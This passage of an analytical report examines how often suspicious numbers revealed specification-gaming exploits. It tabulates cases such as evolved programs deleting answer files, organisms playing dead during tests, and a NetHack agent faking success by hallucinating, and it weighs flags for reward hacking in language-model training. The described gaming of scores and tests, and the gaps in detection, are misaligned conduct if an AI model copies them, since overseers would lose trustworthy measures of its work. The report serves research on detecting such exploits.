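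The published cases can't show how often a suspicious result turns out to be real, because Lehman and colleagues picked their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising. False alarms are probably underreported too, since a result that holds up when checked may appear in a paper as just a good result.

Raising the threshold for a flag helps less than it might seem to. If a stricter threshold brings the share of honest runs flagged back down to 5% but catches only 20 of the 50 exploits, about 30% of flagged runs are exploits.

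A second flag is more useful if it is independent of the first. With the original rates, a second independent flag raises the chance of an exploit from 46% to 93%. If honest runs are flagged at the higher rate, it raises the chance from 17% to 46%, the same as one flag at the original rates. In practice, flags often aren't independent. A real breakthrough would raise both flags, because it would beat the past record and also stand out from its reference runs.

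A proof of the Riemann hypothesis released on 20 November 2026 was correct, though past attempts gave good reason to doubt it. Claimed proofs of this 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines of Lean*. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that some people had wondered whether AI agents might exploit a bug in Lean's checker instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had never seen one do so unasked. Within a day, several independent checkers had accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one. A checker can't judge whether the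 formal statement is the one mathematicians care about, so people have to read that part. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had carefully vetted the statement, and that two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

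## How often numbers alone gave an exploit away

The collection by Lehman and colleagues is the best source for a count, because they asked researchers for first-hand accounts of their experiments. It contains 23 separate exploits in two categories: scores that failed to express what the experimenter wanted, and bugs that evolution found and used. A strange number or curve was the first sign in six cases, and there is no record of the first sign in 15.

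In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a contest of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. At one byte per square, a board a million squares on each side would have taken a trillion bytes.

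The second comes from NERO, a video game in which players train robots by evolution. During development, the robots learned to wiggle up vertical walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game engine.

In the third case, Ecarlat and colleagues were looking for ways to make a robot arm move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They disabled the arm's gripper, expecting that the arm could then only push the box clumsily. The search found ways to hit the box so that the box forced the gripper's fingers open and stuck between them.

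### The count

Lehman and colleagues didn't sort their stories by how the exploits were discovered, so the labels in the table are this report's interpretation. A trigger counts as a number or curve only if the account says somebody found it strange before knowing what the exploit was. A confirmation counts only if somebody inspected something. A published video isn't enough, because a researcher can make one at any time. For Q*bert, the table also uses the Freiburg team's paper, which mentions visual inspection.

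| Exploit | Trigger | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Sims: towers that fell over | Not stated | Not stated |
| Krcah: motionless towers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Krcah: somersaulting poles | Number | Picture |
| GenProg: empty list | Not stated | Not stated |
| GenProg: deleted answer files | Number | Code or data |
| GenProg: sleeping programs | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ellefsen: alternating food and poison | Other (nearly empty networks) | Code or data |
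| Ofria: playing dead in the test | Curve | Code or data |
| Ofria: doing tasks at random | Curve | Not stated |
| Gagné: 20-metre lens | Not stated | Not stated |
| Punch: carbon atoms on one point | Not stated | Not stated |
| Punch: second broken physical law | Not stated | Not stated |
| Schoenauer: impossible rock layers | Picture | Picture |
| Sims: twitching swimmers | Not stated | Not stated |
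| Sims: corner-knocking jumpers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cheney: vibrating robots | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tic-tac-toe: faraway moves | Not stated | Not stated |
| Feldt: aircraft brakes | Number | Code or data |
| NERO: walking up walls | Not stated | Not stated |
| Q*bert: baiting Coily | Not stated | Picture |
| Q*bert: blinking platforms | Not stated | Picture |
| Ecarlat: gripper forced open | Not stated | Not stated |
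| OSCAR-6: arm without a main motor | Number | Picture |

A number or curve was the first sign of six exploits, which came from five projects because Ofria's organisms account for two. Krcah then watched the creatures to find out what was happening, and Moriarty and Miikkulainen watched the arm. The accounts of the other four exploits don't mention a picture at any stage. So numbers can be enough from first suspicion to the end of the investigation, and the clear examples of this are all programs with nothing to watch.

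Only one exploit was clearly discovered by watching the behavior. That is surprisingly few for a field that studies so many simulated creatures that swim and jump, and it's almost certainly an undercount. The NERO developers, for example, were making a video game, so they probably saw the robots climb the walls. The table leaves out such guesses because mixing them with what the researchers reported would make it unreliable.

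### How far the result moves

A few of the labels could reasonably go the other way.

The OSCAR-6 arm is the weakest of the six cases, because the account only implies what first raised suspicion and some readers wouldn't call it an exploit. Ofria's two exploits could count as one case, since he was watching the same curve throughout.

Numbers may have given the exploit away in two other cases. Ellefsen's team was surprised that networks with hardly any connections performed so well, though the researchers may have noticed the networks' size in a diagram rather than as a number. The tic-tac-toe story is a stronger candidate. Lehman and colleagues report a lot of wins and then write that "the reason turned out to be" the crashes, which sounds as if somebody noticed the wins first. But crashing programs are hard to miss, so the crashes may have come to light before the wins did.

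| Way of counting | Number or curve first | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 6 of 23 | 26% |
| Ofria counted once, OSCAR-6 left out | 4 of 21 | 19% |
| Ellefsen and tic-tac-toe added | 8 of 23 | 35% |
| One count per research group | 5 of 15 | 33% |
| Only exploits with a recorded trigger | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Every unrecorded trigger assumed to be a number | 21 of 23 | 91% |

The missing records make the share much more uncertain than the borderline cases do. The share ranges from 19% to 35% depending on how the borderline cases are counted, while the 15 exploits without a recorded trigger could put it anywhere from 26% to 91%.

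The 75% figure counts only exploits whose trigger is known, so it relies on researchers being equally likely to report every kind of trigger. That seems wrong. A strange number makes a good opening to a story, whereas someone who saw a creature fall over will describe the fall without mentioning that this was how they found the exploit. Suppose researchers mentioned 60% of the triggers that were numbers and 15% of all the others. The six recorded numbers would then stand for about 10 exploits, and the two other recorded triggers for about 13. The total would still be 23, but numbers would have been the trigger in 43% of cases.

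### High scores that people welcomed

A score that is too good can also please the people who see it. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to work out what lay underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The score was a standard criterion in geology, based on how well the waves lined up. The algorithm produced layouts with very high scores, which delighted the experimenters. An expert then examined the layouts and found chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which would not have looked like a solution to "anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data".

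A little arithmetic explains how a nonsensical layout can score well. An echo returns after

2 × depth / speed of sound in the rock.

A layer 1,000 metres down, under rock that carries sound at 2,000 metres per second, returns an echo after one second. So does a layer 1,500 metres down under rock that carries sound at 3,000 metres per second. Adding detectors makes it possible to distinguish these two cases, but many layers with odd shapes can produce nearly the right echoes in many more ways, and most of those layouts look nothing like real geology. Schoenauer's team could not have known from the high score alone whether their layout resembled real geology.

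William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. They supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for the arrangement with the lowest energy. It found one that put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it. The physicists patched the model, but the algorithm promptly found a solution that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

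It isn't recorded whether the energies looked suspicious before anyone saw where the atoms were, but they could have. Graphite is the most stable form of carbon at ordinary pressure, and a buckyball has more energy per atom. A legitimate result of the kind the physicists wanted should therefore have had a higher energy per atom than graphite in the same model. A much lower energy would have meant either a major discovery or a flaw in the model. Checking the shortest distance between any two atoms would have been simpler and would have caught the first exploit immediately, though perhaps not the second.

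Christian Gagné's lens system was a milder case. Its score was sound, but the design included a 20-metre lens, which nobody had thought to forbid. Checking the list of dimensions would have been more useful than questioning the score.

More recent cases follow the same pattern. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the earlier paper, collects 26 stories, 16 of them documented for the first time. In one, Jakob Foerster and colleagues were training teams of fighters for the strategy game StarCraft II. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought the training was going as planned until they looked at the behaviour and saw the fighters running out of the area in which the trained program controlled them. The game's built-in AI, which was already fairly competent, then took over and won the battles.

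In another story, Bird and Layzell were evolving a circuit that should oscillate steadily at 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit had a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope, which draws a signal on a screen, showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit had become a radio and was amplifying signals from nearby computers. The scoring sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles, and some of the radio signals were stable for that long. Scoring the same circuit again for a full second would probably have revealed the problem without an oscilloscope.

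Even when people find a result hard to believe, they may not ask the right question about it. Physicists in Lausanne were in awe when a program trained by reinforcement learning held the plasma in their fusion reactor stable for two seconds, which they hadn't thought possible. The result was real, but the program had used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists could recognise the problem because they knew what the coils were for, and they asked for the program not to be used again.

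The closest case to Krcah's in the new collection comes from NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The task was to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues were surprised when their agent succeeded 40% of the time, since earlier methods had often failed. They analysed its games and found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a yellow mold, ate it and began to hallucinate, which makes each monster appear to keep changing into another. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the scoring program counted a success.

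Dharna and colleagues report the surprise before the analysis, but they don't say that it prompted the analysis. Researchers would probably want to see how their agent set a new record even if it hadn't surprised them.

### Why there is no true rate

Six out of 23 is a rough estimate. Even if the exploits were a random sample with perfect records, the usual 95% interval would run from about 10% to 48%. They aren't a random sample, and the ways they were chosen bias the estimate in different directions.

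Lehman and colleagues picked 32 of their 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. This selection probably favours exploits people can picture, because a creature that somersaults instead of jumping makes a better story than an accounting error in a log file. But the editors were looking for surprise, and a number can also astonish a researcher.

The larger problem is that nobody can submit an exploit they never noticed. Suppose 100 exploits occur, and 20 produce a strange number while 80 have ordinary scores. If researchers discover 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second, they find 18 exploits with strange numbers and 24 with ordinary scores. Strange numbers would then appear in 43% of known exploits but only 20% of all exploits. The flying robot at Tsukuba had an ordinary curve, and its exploit would have gone unnoticed if the teacher hadn't asked for a video.

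Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind keeps the best-known larger list, but neither of two copies of it records how the exploits were discovered either. A copy from 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, with columns for a description, the people involved, the original source and a video or image. A later copy, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 entries and separates the intended goal, the behaviour and the flawed goal.

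The list also omits triggers that other sources recorded. Sixteen of the 62 entries in the 2024 copy describe exploits from the table above, including every case in which a number was the first sign except the OSCAR-6 arm. The aircraft entry mentions a perfect score but not that it made Feldt suspicious. The entry on Krcah's creatures leaves out the tenfold improvement, the GenProg entry leaves out the sudden appearance of many perfect programs, and the entry on Ofria's organisms leaves out the rising curve. Anyone who repeated the count from the list alone would find no case in which a number was the first sign.

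The list serves its purpose well, which is to show that optimizers game their goals. But its entries record the score and the trick without saying how the exploit was found, so readers of stories like Q*bert and Tetris can assume an account of the discovery that nobody reported.

### Which flags worked, and what they needed

The table compares the different kinds of flag across the number-first cases and the cases from language models and GPU code. A flag "worked" if it probably or certainly came before anyone knew what the exploit was.

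| Flag | Where it worked | What it needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Past a hard bound | No clear case | A limit from physics or logic, and its assumptions |
| Far above past results | Krcah's poles, perhaps the NetHack agent | Earlier scores on the same task |
| Perfect too early | Feldt's aircraft | A firm idea of how hard the task is |
| Sudden jump | GenProg's deleted files, Su's language model | Regular scores from before the jump |
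| Out of line with reference runs | Su's language model, OSCAR-6 | Comparable runs without the fault |
| Movement in something meant to stay level | Both of Ofria's exploits | An experiment designed to hold it level |
| Spread between repeated tests | Perhaps Sakana's GPU code | More than one measurement |

The empty first row is surprising, because a score that breaks a hard bound is the best numerical evidence of an exploit. One reason is that somebody has to calculate the bound, and there is no record of anyone doing so before any of the six discoveries. Another is that many exploits produce scores well below the bound, as the tests on GPU code showed.

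People sometimes don't use a bound even when it is easy to check. In the NetHack task, the Oracle is never on the first level. One line of code comparing each success with the agent's level would have shown that the successes were impossible, whether the rate was 40% or 4%. But somebody had to think of checking the level, and there was little reason to before the hallucination was discovered.

A bound can also be wrong because it rests on a false assumption. In 2014, Mario Krenn wrote a program that designed quantum optics experiments, and gave it two crystals that each emit a pair of entangled photons. Each pair could be in three matching states, such as both red, both green or both blue, so Krenn took 3 × 3 = 9 as the upper limit for the entanglement of all four photons. A week later the program had reached 10. Krenn found that the result was legitimate after several days of discussion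 with his doctoral supervisor, Anton Zeilinger. The limit holds only if each crystal supplies one pair. The program had arranged the experiment so that all four photons came from either one crystal or the other, with both possibilities in superposition, which added a further way for them to be entangled.

Past results are the easiest comparison because most researchers already have them, but an improvement over them is also easy to explain away. Krcah's improvement was surprising because it was nearly tenfold. A 20% improvement would have looked like success, as it did for the boat in CoastRunners.

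Feldt's suspicion depended on a belief about how hard the problem was, and people differ in such beliefs. Schoenauer's team also had very high scores on a hard problem, but they were delighted. The difference may be that Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, and the result contradicted this almost at once. When the score is good, a specific expectation such as "this should take 100 generations" is harder to forget than a general sense that the problem is hard, and anyone can write it down before starting.

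Reference runs replace the belief with data, but it takes a lot of them to say anything from rank alone. If n reference runs and a new run are all alike, the new run has the highest score with probability

1 / (n + 1).

With three reference runs, an ordinary run will score highest 25% of the time by chance, and it takes 19 reference runs to bring that down to 5%. Some run is always the highest, so an engineer who looks through 16 curves for the oddest one will always find something. Su's comparison was convincing because the gap was so large, 95% against about 5%.

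The runs also have to be comparable and clean. Deng and colleagues found that the exploit started at different times in identical runs, so a single reference run may differ from the new one only because the exploit hasn't appeared in it yet. That difference is useful to an engineer comparing scores at a fixed step, but the comparison is misleading if the exploit appeared in the reference run first.

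A quantity that should stay constant gives a much clearer signal of an exploit, because an engineer can interpret a change in it without knowing how good a legitimate solution could be. But Ofria had such a quantity only because of how the experiment was designed. In ordinary training the score is supposed to rise, so an engineer has to find something else that should stay constant, such as the number of files in a test folder or the score of a deliberately broken program.

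The gap between a training score and a second score is meant to provide this for language models. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) puts both on a scale from 0 to 1 and plots progress on held-out problems against progress in training. In a healthy run, the two rise together, so the curve follows the diagonal. If training progress has reached 0.8 when held-out progress is 0.5, the gap is 0.3. A related measure, the speed of held-out progress divided by the speed of training progress, should stay near 1.

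A model trained with 16 answers per problem kept that ratio near 1 through the middle 80% of training. Two others, trained with four answers per problem, stayed well below the diagonal. The curves alone don't justify the paper's claim that this is the signature of reward hacking, because a model that memorises its training problems would produce the same gap without exploiting any flaw in the grader. The ratio is also of little use when training progress has nearly stopped, because both numbers in it are then tiny.

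This flag requires only a second set of problems and a score that the exploit doesn't inflate, with no assumptions about difficulty and no earlier runs. If the same flawed judge marks both sets, as in Su's project, an exploit can raise both scores and leave no gap.
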